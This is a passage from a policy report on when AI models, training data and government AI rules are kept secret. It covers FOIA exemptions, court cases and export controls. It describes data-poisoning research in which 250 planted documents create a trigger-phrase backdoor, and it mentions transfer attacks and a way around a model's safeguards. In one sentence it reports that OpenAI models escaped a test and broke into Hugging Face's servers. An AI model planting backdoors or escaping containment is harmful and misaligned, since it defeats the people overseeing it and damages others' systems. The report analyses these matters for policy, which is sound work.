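All this depends on the definition of personal data, which has been in dispute since November 2025, when the European Commission proposed changing it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, data would no longer have counted as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. A company that downloaded a model might then have argued that the weights weren't personal data in its hands. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal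 data."

The member states' governments also opposed it. They announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the present definition but adds wording on when a person counts as identifiable (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Negotiations on a final text could not begin until the European Parliament agreed its own position, so the EDPB's test continued to apply.

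Copyright law raises much the same question, because anyone who distributes the weights of a model that contains most of a novel may be distributing copies of the novel. Ahmed and colleagues report that a German court accepted that a model can itself be an infringing copy, though the ruling was under appeal when they wrote. In the US cases against Meta and Anthropic, by contrast, the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce much of their work. Cooper and colleagues point out that a rule like the German one would be hardest on developers who publish their weights, and see no good policy reason to treat them more harshly than those who keep them closed.

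### Planting material in the training data

Training data can also expose a model to attack. Developers collect much of a language model's training data from websites that other people control. An attacker who knows which websites they use can try to plant material on them, which is called data poisoning. In 2023, Carlini and others concluded that such attacks were practical. For example, an attacker might edit a page that anyone can change or take over an abandoned web address.

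Researchers used to think that size protected large models because an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100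 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

They found the same pattern when they poisoned the examples used for fine-tuning, this time to make a model obey harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

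Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model something more complicated, such as inserting a security flaw into code it writes. The largest commercial models also have far more than 13 billion weights. In a related test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor, so the effect of an attack early in training might fade before release.

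Souly and colleagues assumed that the attacker could already get documents into the training data. They didn't measure how much a published list of sources would help with that, which probably depends on how widely the developer collects data. The list would add little if the developer collects most of the public web, since an attacker could post almost anywhere, but it would show which sites to target if the developer uses a few hundred chosen ones. Because the list describes a model that the developer has already trained, it helps only if the next model uses the same sources.

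Publishing the training data helps defenders, who can search them for suspicious documents. Noticing that 250 documents contain the same odd phrase is easier than discovering the trigger by prompting the finished model, although someone still has to think of looking for it. Poisoning is less of a risk for the tax office, because its training data come from its own investigations. To plant examples, a gang would have to file returns, get inspectors to examine them, and hope the inspectors reached the wrong conclusion.

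An attacker can also use a published training set to build a substitute for the hidden model and prepare a transfer attack. Training the substitute on the same data should help the attack transfer, but Goodfellow and colleagues' test on digit readers doesn't show how much, because it included no networks trained on different images. Training a substitute for a tax classifier might take an afternoon on a laptop, but few attackers could afford to train a large language model, even with all the data.

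Publishing only part of the data can create a privacy risk for the rest. If a tax office released the files of a few thousand consenting taxpayers, an attacker could use them to train reference models and then test whether other people's files were in the part the office kept secret.

### Limiting the influence of one record

Developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicate passages before training, but that gives no guarantee about any particular person. Differential privacy does. It compares two training runs that are identical except that one includes a certain record and the other doesn't. Because training involves chance, each run could produce many different models. The training method is differentially private if, for any set S of possible models,

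P(the model is in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(the model is in S, without the record) + δ

and the same is true with the two runs swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities can differ, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Smaller values give more privacy.

This leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Any such attack examines a model and answers yes or no. Let S be all the models for which it answers yes. If the record was in the training data, the probability that the model is in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If the record wasn't, that probability is the false-positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

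true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of the people who weren't in the data as members can correctly identify at most about 7.4% of those who were, because e^ε is about 7.39.

The limit is much weaker for an attacker who will tolerate more mistakes. At a false-positive rate of 20%, the formula gives a figure above 100%, which rules out nothing. Swapping the two runs and counting "no" answers gives a second limit:

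true-positive rate ≤ 1 − (1 − 0.20) / 7.39 ≈ 89%

These limits apply to the best possible attack on the most exposed record, so real attacks may be far less successful. The limits also hold regardless of how the attacker accesses the model, even if its weights are published. Explaining the model's decisions doesn't weaken them either, as long as the explanations don't use the training records again.

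Ordinary training updates a model's weights by combining the adjustments computed from each example in a batch. Private training caps the size of each example's adjustment before combining them, then adds random noise to the total. A pattern that appears in thousands of examples is strong enough to be learned despite the noise, but a detail that appears in only one is likely to be lost.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-weight language model with 1 billion weights that Google trained with this method. The model has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the 7.4% limit applies to it. The researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data, and in no case did it reproduce the next 50 exactly or almost exactly. Every earlier Gemma model that Google trained without differential privacy memorized a measurable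 amount of its training data.

However, the guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person. A long document may fill several sequences, and the developers' sampling could include the same document up to seven times, counting each copy separately. For someone whose details appear in two sequences, ε in effect doubles to 4, and the limit at 1% false positives rises from 7.4% to about 55%. With three sequences, the guarantee is practically worthless, although the model may still reveal nothing about that person.

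Differential privacy also made the model less capable. Sinha and colleagues compared the model with Gemma 3, a newer Google model of the same size trained without it, and with OpenAI's much older GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
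| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

VaultGemma's developers estimate that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 may have other causes, since VaultGemma uses the previous generation's data and design. The largest proportional loss was in general knowledge, plausibly because private training handles a fact that appears in only a few passages much as it handles a private detail. A model that knows fewer facts may also make more of them up, a problem that *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines.

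A less demanding option is to train the model normally on public text and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning on sensitive records. This protects those records, but Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can mislead people, because the model may already have memorized personal details from the web. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its patients' notes could reasonably accept that risk, since its main duty is to those patients. A tax office that needs only a small classifier could train the whole model with differential privacy and measure how many more frauds it missed as a result.

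### How far can a developer treat data and internals separately?

How much a model can reveal about its data depends heavily on its size. A logistic classifier with 1,000 weights trained on a million tax returns has a thousandth of a weight for each return, so it can't store them, although an unusual return might still affect the weights enough for someone to detect it. Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion weights, enough to store several whole books. A tax office that uses a simple model can therefore treat the security of the weights and the privacy of the returns as nearly separate questions. Publishing a large language model's weights may also publish some of its training data, so its developer has to consider the two together.

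Other internals, such as a threshold, a description of the architecture or the program that trains the model, contain no taxpayer records, so the reason to hide them is to prevent the gaming and attacks discussed earlier rather than to protect privacy. A detailed decision tree is an exception, because its branches can describe individual people.

Training data are less useful than weights for attacking a model. An attacker with the weights can calculate a misleading input straight away, but one with only the data must first train a substitute model, or find a way to plant documents and wait for the developer to train another model.

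Differential privacy doesn't remove the security risk either. Anyone who downloads VaultGemma can compute its gradients and fine-tune it as easily as any other open-weight model. The privacy guarantee also doesn't extend to poisoning, because it limits the effect of a single sequence, and an attacker can plant 250 documents that all train the model toward the same behavior.

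## On what grounds do governments withhold their own AI systems and rules?

A government needs a legal ground as well as a technical argument to keep an AI system secret. In the US, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency has to release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The exemptions describe harms, such as damage to national security, and don't distinguish between code, weights and training data. Officials have to work out which records would cause those harms if released.

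### How security classification works

US officials mark information as secret under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in December 2009 and the Trump and Biden administrations kept. The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* sets out four conditions, and information has to meet all of them:

- An official with the authority to classify information makes the decision.
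- The US government owns or controls the information, or the information was produced by or for it.
- The information falls into at least one of eight categories.
- The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

None of the eight categories mentions AI, but several could cover it, including weapons systems, intelligence methods, codes and ciphers, scientific matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. Abstract mathematics can qualify too. In a 1993 case decided under an earlier order, a court let the National Security Agency withhold mathematical principles and techniques from one of its treatises. A model that identifies military targets would easily fit these categories, but a tax office would struggle to explain how its fraud classifier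 affects national security.

The order sets three levels of secrecy based on the harm that officials expect from disclosure. Information is Confidential if they expect damage, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, to avoid embarrassment or to restrain competition.

Courts accept that any prediction of damage from disclosure is partly speculative, so officials don't have to prove that the damage would happen. Courts also accept the "mosaic theory", which holds that an adversary can combine harmless facts into a dangerous picture, much as a postcode and a birth date together can identify a taxpayer. The theory is sometimes right, but an agency can use it to defend withholding almost anything.

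FOIA's Exemption 1 covers only information that officials have properly classified, not information they could have classified but didn't. They may still classify information after someone requests it, but only record by record and under the direction of a senior official.

### Other FOIA exemptions

Agencies used Exemption 1, which covers classified information, for only 0.49% of FOIA requests in 2018. They can withhold unclassified AI systems on other grounds.

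Exemption 3 of the US Freedom of Information Act covers records that another statute protects. Section 6103 of the tax code, for example, protects the standards the IRS uses to choose returns for audit, and the data used to set them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. Congress added this protection in 1981, after an appeals court sided with researchers who wanted the agency's audit data. Congress protected both the standards and the data to prevent evasion, although the usual view is that officials withhold a model's workings for security and its data for privacy.

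Exemption 7(E) covers law enforcement techniques, procedures and guidelines whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to risk helping people get around the law. Courts disagree about whether an agency has to show this risk for techniques and procedures or only for guidelines, but the risk is easy to show. In *Mayer Brown v. IRS* (2009), an appeals court let the tax service withhold guidelines for settling disputes over a type of tax shelter, and held that even a chance of a reasonably expected risk was enough. The court's test doesn't depend on how difficult or expensive it would be for people to change what a rule measures, which Cofone and Strandburg thought should largely decide the matter.

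Exemption 4 protects companies' confidential business information, and Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations and legal advice.

If only part of a record is exempt, the agency has to release any non-exempt part it can reasonably separate. A tax office could not withhold a whole report on its classifier just because one page lists the thresholds. It would have to black out the thresholds and release the error rates, unless it could show that the error rates were also exempt.

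### How closely do courts check?

FOIA puts the burden of proof on the agency and requires judges to decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. But judges rarely read the withheld records. They usually rely on sworn statements from officials, often with an index describing each record, and accept a national security claim if it seems "logical or plausible".

An agency's statements to a court may not show what it is withholding. In 1981, the Washington Post asked the Pentagon for records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Tehran. The dispute grew to 2,000 documents, so the court appointed an expert to examine a sample, which courts rarely do. The Pentagon then reconsidered and released many of the documents, including the text of an Associated Press news report. The Pentagon had not told the court that it was withholding a news story.

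*Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) tested how much the quality of these statements matters. Perlin collected court decisions on Exemption 1 since the 2009 order and scored the government's statements from 0 to 3 without looking at who had won. A statement scored 0 if it did little more than repeat standard phrases, and 3 if it described a specific harm and explained how disclosure would cause it.

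| Government's statement | Decisions | Upheld | Undecided | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly inadequate (0) | 21 | 16 (76.2%) | 3 | 2 |
| Ambiguous (1 or 2) | 44 | 33 (75.0%) | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly adequate (3) | 41 | 35 (85.4%) | 4 | 2 |

Perlin found no statistically significant link between the quality of a statement and the result, and concluded that most courts simply approve what the government tells them. The sample is too small to show that quality makes no difference. Based on these numbers, a clearly adequate statement might raise the government's chance of winning by as much as 30 percentage points or lower it by as much as 12. The stronger evidence for Perlin's conclusion is that 16 of the 21 clearly inadequate statements succeeded, although judges could have asked for more detail in all of those cases. The scores were one person's judgement, but ten students who scored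 a sample gave the same marks on average.

An agency can write a poor statement about a record that is dangerous to release, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the records should have been public. Judges also don't always defer to agencies. The Department of Justice's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) summarises a ruling against the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, in which the judge found "little more than boilerplate language" and held that deference "is not equivalent to acquiescence".

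### Project Maven: withholding everything

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to help pick out drone targets. Google worked on it until staff protests led it to withdraw. In 2018, The Intercept asked the Pentagon for documents about Google's part in the project. The Pentagon found 5,000 pages and withheld all of them.

The Pentagon claimed that some pages contained trade secrets, internal deliberations or personal information. For the whole set, it relied on Exemption 3 and a statute, 10 U.S.C. 130e, that protects "critical infrastructure security information". The statute covers sensitive but unclassified information, so the Pentagon didn't need to meet the conditions of Executive Order 13526. But it had to show that the records would reveal weaknesses in its critical infrastructure, and that the public interest in disclosure did not outweigh the danger.

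Lisa Hershman, then the Pentagon's acting chief management officer, signed the memo that made this case. She accepted that publication would have some value but considered the risk "extremely significant". She argued that information about Maven, "individually or in the aggregate", would show an adversary the capabilities and vulnerabilities of the Pentagon's approach to AI, and that the adversary could then disrupt military operations and endanger lives. The phrase "in the aggregate" is another use of the mosaic theory, which explains how the memo could cover 5,000 pages without discussing each one.

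The Intercept replied that the statute mainly concerns physical things, and quoted its references to explosives, hazardous chemicals and pipelines. It also found it incredible that documents about software development could cause such harm. Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, doubted that all 5,000 pages had to be withheld. He called blanket use of this exemption "the path of least resistance", because it spares an agency a slow and expensive review.

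Aftergood's objection is better than The Intercept's. Documents about software can be dangerous if they help an enemy fool it, for instance by showing which vehicles a model fails to recognise, but different documents carry different risks. The Intercept wanted to know which 38 classes of object Maven was meant to detect, how often the system raised false alarms, and whether Google's work was really not for lethal use. The Pentagon responded to all three questions in the same way, without answering them. A list of the 38 classes might help an enemy choose what to hide and how. An overall rate of false alarms would help much less, because it measures how often the system flags something harmless, and it matters a great deal to people who live under the drones. An honest answer about the purpose of Google's work would give an enemy almost no help in evading detection.

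### Brennan Center v. NYPD: deciding record by record

New York City's police department (NYPD) uses software to predict where crimes such as burglaries and shootings will happen, which helps it decide where to send officers. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked for records about this software in June 2016. The department refused to release any, so the center sued that December under New York State's Freedom of Information Law. The law has exemptions similar to the federal ones, including one for non-routine investigative techniques.

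The department disclosed during the case that it had tested products from three companies and then built its own system. Its main argument concerned the notes of Evan Levine, the assistant commissioner who had developed the system. The department's lawyers warned that publishing the code or the weights of the variables would let a programmer "use public databases and make the same predictions". They argued that criminals could then work out where the police would be, which might put officers in danger.

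The Brennan Center responded by narrowing its request from the algorithm and code to the system's past inputs and outputs. It argued that these couldn't affect current or future investigations without the code, but would help the public see whether the system was biased.

Jaffe (2017), in *Brennan Ctr. for Justice v New York City Police Dept*, treated each kind of record separately:

| Record | Result |
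|---|---|
| Algorithm and code | No decision, because the center had withdrawn its request |
| Levine's notes | Release |
| Past predictions | Release, except for the most recent six months |
| Past input data | Refused, because the center had to make a new request |
| Emails with software companies | Release, without phone and social security numbers |
| Summary of the companies' trial results | The judge would read it in private first |

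Jaffe refused the input data on procedural grounds, because the center had asked for them so late that the department hadn't had a fair chance to object. Jaffe did not rule that data are more sensitive than a model's workings.

The department lost on the emails because it offered little evidence. Its witness on trade secrets, a police official, gave no facts about the companies' market. Jaffe called the fear that other companies would stop offering their products "fatally speculative". She also rejected the claim that releasing the notes and past predictions would endanger the department's computer systems, because no expert had explained how.

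The department asked Jaffe to reconsider. In *Affidavit in Support of Motion for Leave to Reargue*, Mbaye (2018), a lawyer for the city, pointed out that the judge had addressed the danger to computer systems but not the separate argument that Levine's notes revealed a non-routine technique. This criticism was fair, since the judgment lists both exemptions but gives reasons on only one. Mbaye also compared the algorithm to the department's mobile X-ray units, which a court had allowed it to keep secret. Jaffe still denied the motion in July 2018, and the department had to hand over its developer's notes. Because she gave no reasons on the second exemption, the case offers little guidance on whether an algorithm counts as a non-routine technique.

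The Brennan Center received about 2,600 pages between November 2018 and April 2019, nearly three years after its first request. The pages included maps of past predictions and records of the tests on commercial products. In July 2018, the center had also requested the input data in its *Freedom of Information Law Request* (2018), the new request that Jaffe had called for.

Past predictions could pose some risk even without the code, despite the center's claim that they are harmless. If the inputs came from public databases, as the department's lawyers implied, a skilled programmer could use them with the published predictions to train a rough copy of the system. The six-month delay doesn't prevent this, because a copy trained on old predictions can make new ones. But a burglar can already use public crime maps to avoid busy areas, and a copy would not show how many officers were on duty on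 a given night. The department never showed how much more a criminal would learn from its model than from those maps.

### The White House's rules for AI models

The records in the first two disputes described systems the government uses. In 2026 the White House withheld its rules for reviewing private companies' models before release.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, concerns "covered frontier models" but doesn't define the term. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for determining which models are advanced enough to qualify. Agencies had the same 60 days to develop a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company, and help choose "trusted partners" to get it before the public. The order also created a clearinghouse,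 later named GOLD EAGLE, where companies and agencies coordinate the repair of software flaws.

According to Mondaq, the White House had earlier considered a 90-day review, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Mondaq adds that companies may feel they have little choice, because refusing could damage their reputation and invite scrutiny.

On 3 August, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the administration's AI framework was complete. The official wouldn't reveal its contents, and said that even though they were unclassified, the White House wouldn't necessarily "broadcast them to everyone". Officials also refused to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The next day, several large technology companies went to Washington to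 review it, according to Forlini (2026).

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended briefings. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a non-profit group's court filing, collects these reports. The framework apparently covers only closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but doesn't clearly define which capabilities are advanced or which could threaten national security. Officials from several parts of the administration would review each model for 30 days. During the review, the government would hold the model in a high-security environment and log all access, and even the developer's employees would have limited access.

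The White House's defenders justified the secrecy by citing national security and the fact that the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, replied that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". This distinction makes sense because a developer who knew the exact benchmark could train a model to score just below the threshold, and knowing who carries out the review or how long it lasts wouldn't help with that.

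The criticism came from both parties' usual allies. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that more than two dozen organisations had signed a letter asking for the framework to be published. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. They argued that public debate would help the US keep its lead over China. Senators similarly argued in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that clear standards would strengthen national security by encouraging people to build and use American models. They asked for an unclassified explanation of the government's policy on access to models, with a classified annex if necessary. But the framework was still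 unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies under FOIA for the framework, the names of participants and the legal authority for the programme. It received nothing, and on 1 September it sued all four agencies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). It wanted the procedures, which the government had already shown to selected companies. Its *Complaint* (2026) states that it wasn't seeking classified information, which included the benchmarks and thresholds.

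According to its complaint, companies outside the scheme can't find out why they were left out, courts can't review rules they haven't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials choose trusted partners on merit or as a favour. There is also a safety argument for disclosure. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts of what went wrong, but the evaluators couldn't know whether the government's review tests for the same failure. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, added that the administration had a record of using its powers to favour or punish companies.

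The two sides agreed in September to narrow the request. But on 30 October the government refused to release the documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. In its letter, ONCD withheld all 30 records (60 pages) and claimed that it couldn't separate out anything for release. Protect Democracy posted the letter online with an index of the records.

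| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order from May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters naming trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The claim under Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The exemption applies only to classified information, so either the remark was wrong or someone classified the framework later. Executive Order 13526 allows information to be classified later, but a judge might ask what had changed after officials discussed the document with companies. ONCD wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage" to national security, which is close to the wording for Top Secret information but doesn't match any of the three classification levels.

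For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law protects cyber threat warnings and defensive measures that companies share with the government. It might cover some details in the emails, but it is less obvious how it could cover a framework the government wrote itself.

Whether Exemption 5 applies depends partly on whether the framework is final, because the privilege for deliberations protects drafts and advice but not a policy that an agency has adopted. The official described the framework as complete on 3 August, but Forlini reported that companies were reviewing the "current draft" a day later. The government also claims the privilege for presidential communications, which can protect final documents. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, argued in The Daily Signal that ONCD and the other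 agencies don't have executive privilege.

The government's case is strongest for the emails. It argues that the names of trusted partners come from the developers' confidential customer lists, which are ordinary business secrets. Thieves could also use a list of everyone with early access to a powerful model to work out where to look for it. But that doesn't justify hiding how officials choose the partners. A claim that all seven pages of the framework are inseparable from secrets is also hard to believe, because Executive Order 14409 had already published some of what the framework must contain, such as the 30-day limit.

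No ruling on these claims had been reported as of early November 2026. If Perlin's figures are a guide, the government has a good chance of winning on Exemption 1 even with a weak explanation. It didn't claim that exemption for the draft order, so it would have to persuade the judge about that document separately.

### SyRI: losing the system instead of the document

Secrecy can also make a government lose the system it wants to protect, as happened with System Risk Indication (SyRI), a Dutch government program for finding welfare, tax and employment fraud. A city or agency could ask the social affairs ministry to run SyRI on a particular neighbourhood. The program combined records such as those on work, benefits, taxes, property and debts, replaced the names with codes, and compared the records with a risk model. If someone's record matched, officials restored the name and could begin an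 investigation.

Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued the state, arguing that SyRI breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A government may interfere with that right in order to fight fraud, but only if the interference is necessary and proportionate. Unlike requesters suing under FOIA, the plaintiffs didn't have to show that a record fell outside an exemption.

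The state refused to publish SyRI's risk model or its indicators, for fear that people would game them. It told the judges that the system made fairly simple comparisons and did not learn by itself, but it didn't give them the information they needed to confirm this.

In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled against the state. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that governments may use new technology for it, but they found that the law behind SyRI had too few safeguards and made the system too hard to check. The state had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, which created a risk of bias against poor people and immigrants. Without seeing the model or its indicators, nobody could tell whether the state had dealt with that risk. The court held that the law breached Article 8 and had no binding force, and the government did not appeal.

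The Dutch court treated the lack of information as a reason to doubt that the system was proportionate. It did not find that gaming was impossible or order the state to publish the risk model. The state kept the model secret but could no longer use it, whereas a US agency that gives a vague explanation may still keep its document secret, as 16 did in Perlin's sample, and keep using whatever the document describes. The Dutch state might have done better to show the model to the judges or an independent inspector, which would not have revealed it to potential cheats.

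### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires more openness about high-risk systems than US law does, but it has two large exceptions for governments.

First, the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. Lawmakers said this was because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. Campaign groups such as European Digital Rights objected that governments could use the label to avoid the Act's safeguards. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion somewhat, because a military system that the police also use comes under the Act. But a government initially decides whether a system qualifies, and outsiders can't easily challenge that decision if they don't know the system exists.

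The other exception concerns a register of high-risk systems. Most entries are public, but systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Entries in this section leave out the short description, required in public entries, of the data a system uses and how it works. Other public bodies must also submit a summary of their assessment of a system's effects on people's rights, but police and border agencies don't have to.

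This keeps information secret by type of agency, without requiring anyone to show that a particular entry would help someone break the law. A two-sentence description of a system that checks whether travel documents are genuine might help a forger, but a similar description of a system that sorts asylum applications by language probably wouldn't help anyone cheat.

The Act treats welfare and tax differently from policing. A system that decides who receives or loses public benefits belongs in the public part of the register, with a description of its logic. Under the Act's preamble, the administrative work of tax and customs authorities does not count as law enforcement, so a classifier that only selects tax returns for audit would probably not appear in either part of the register.

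## Can a government make a private company's model or research secret?

US officials can't classify a company's model just because they think it is dangerous. Executive Order 13526, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. If a company adapts a model for the Pentagon under contract, officials may be able to classify the result. But the most capable models belong to companies that trained them at their own expense for ordinary customers. The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security.

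Three other sets of US rules can reach private information, though each covers only part of what an AI company has:

| Power | Weights | Code | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data rule | Perhaps, if someone could extract nuclear secrets from them | Only if it contains nuclear secrets | Only on nuclear subjects |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Hardly ever, because companies don't patent them | Only methods in a patent application | Only if they describe an invention in a patent application |
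| Export controls | Yes, unless the developer publishes them | Generally yes, unless the developer publishes it | Generally not, if the author publishes them openly |

### Nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. The Act calls this information Restricted Data, and lawyers call it "born secret". It includes all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing material such as plutonium, and on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. The government can ask a court to stop someone from revealing Restricted Data. Revealing it is a crime if the person means to injure the US, or has reason to believe the data will help others do so.

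Officials have rarely used this power against private inventions. The Federation of American Scientists once described SILEX, a privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers, as the only case, but corrected itself after current and former officials recalled a similar laser process and some fusion technology from the early 1970s. In 1972, the government also told "any person" working on ways to separate isotopes to report any process that worked, so it could give them secrecy instructions.

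According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, a chatbot that explained how to build a nuclear weapon might be revealing Restricted Data, even if it had pieced the explanation together from public sources. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. Users of an open-weight model can remove any filter. If someone could extract nuclear secrets from its weights, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data from the moment training put the secrets there.

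This reading of the Act is plausible, but no court is known to have applied it to a model. It would also put developers in a difficult position, because people without a security clearance don't know which facts are secret and so can't test a model for them. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and a procedure for checking models, especially for small developers without government contacts. They also doubt that developers could plead ignorance after warning publicly that their models might help people make nuclear weapons. If courts agreed, companies would have a reason to publish fewer warnings.

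The Act doesn't cover most other AI models and research that people worry about, such as a model that can find flaws in software or help someone design a virus, or a paper on how to train models more cheaply.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act covers US patent applications. If a defence agency decides that publishing an application might harm national security, the Patent Office can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. It can do this even if the government didn't pay for the invention and has no stake in it. An inventor who reveals the invention without permission commits a crime. Orders last up to a year, but the office can renew them. About 6,000 were in force in the early 2020s, according to the office's figures.

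Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic filed a patent application in 2007, and the patent office issued secrecy orders on it in 2009 and 2013 at the Air Force's request. The Air Force refused to compensate them for lost sales, so they sued. In 2015, a federal judge let them pursue compensation but wouldn't consider whether the Invention Secrecy Act violated their freedom of speech, because the orders had ended by then.

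The office has also applied the Act to algorithms. In 1987 it ordered three Israeli researchers to keep secret a method of proving identity without revealing a password, although they had already described it to colleagues. It soon withdrew the order.

An AI company can avoid the Invention Secrecy Act by not applying for a patent. Companies usually protect weights and training methods as trade secrets instead, so officials may never see an application. A secrecy order would also do little to conceal a method that a researcher has already published.

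### Export controls

Export controls restrict what people can send abroad or share with foreigners. In January 2025, the Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule extended them to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted published weights, an exception that *The Open Weight Paradox* compares to guarding a factory while its blueprints are online. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

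A year later, the same administration imposed a much broader restriction on one company. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote privately to Anthropic, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone.

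Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government didn't publish evidence that would let outsiders judge.

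Two weeks later, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos and allowed access for their foreign staff and Anthropic's, Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

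The legal basis for Lutnick's letter was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department advised that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it didn't already have that power. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, but his letter covered every foreigner. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the department's head of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't need to.

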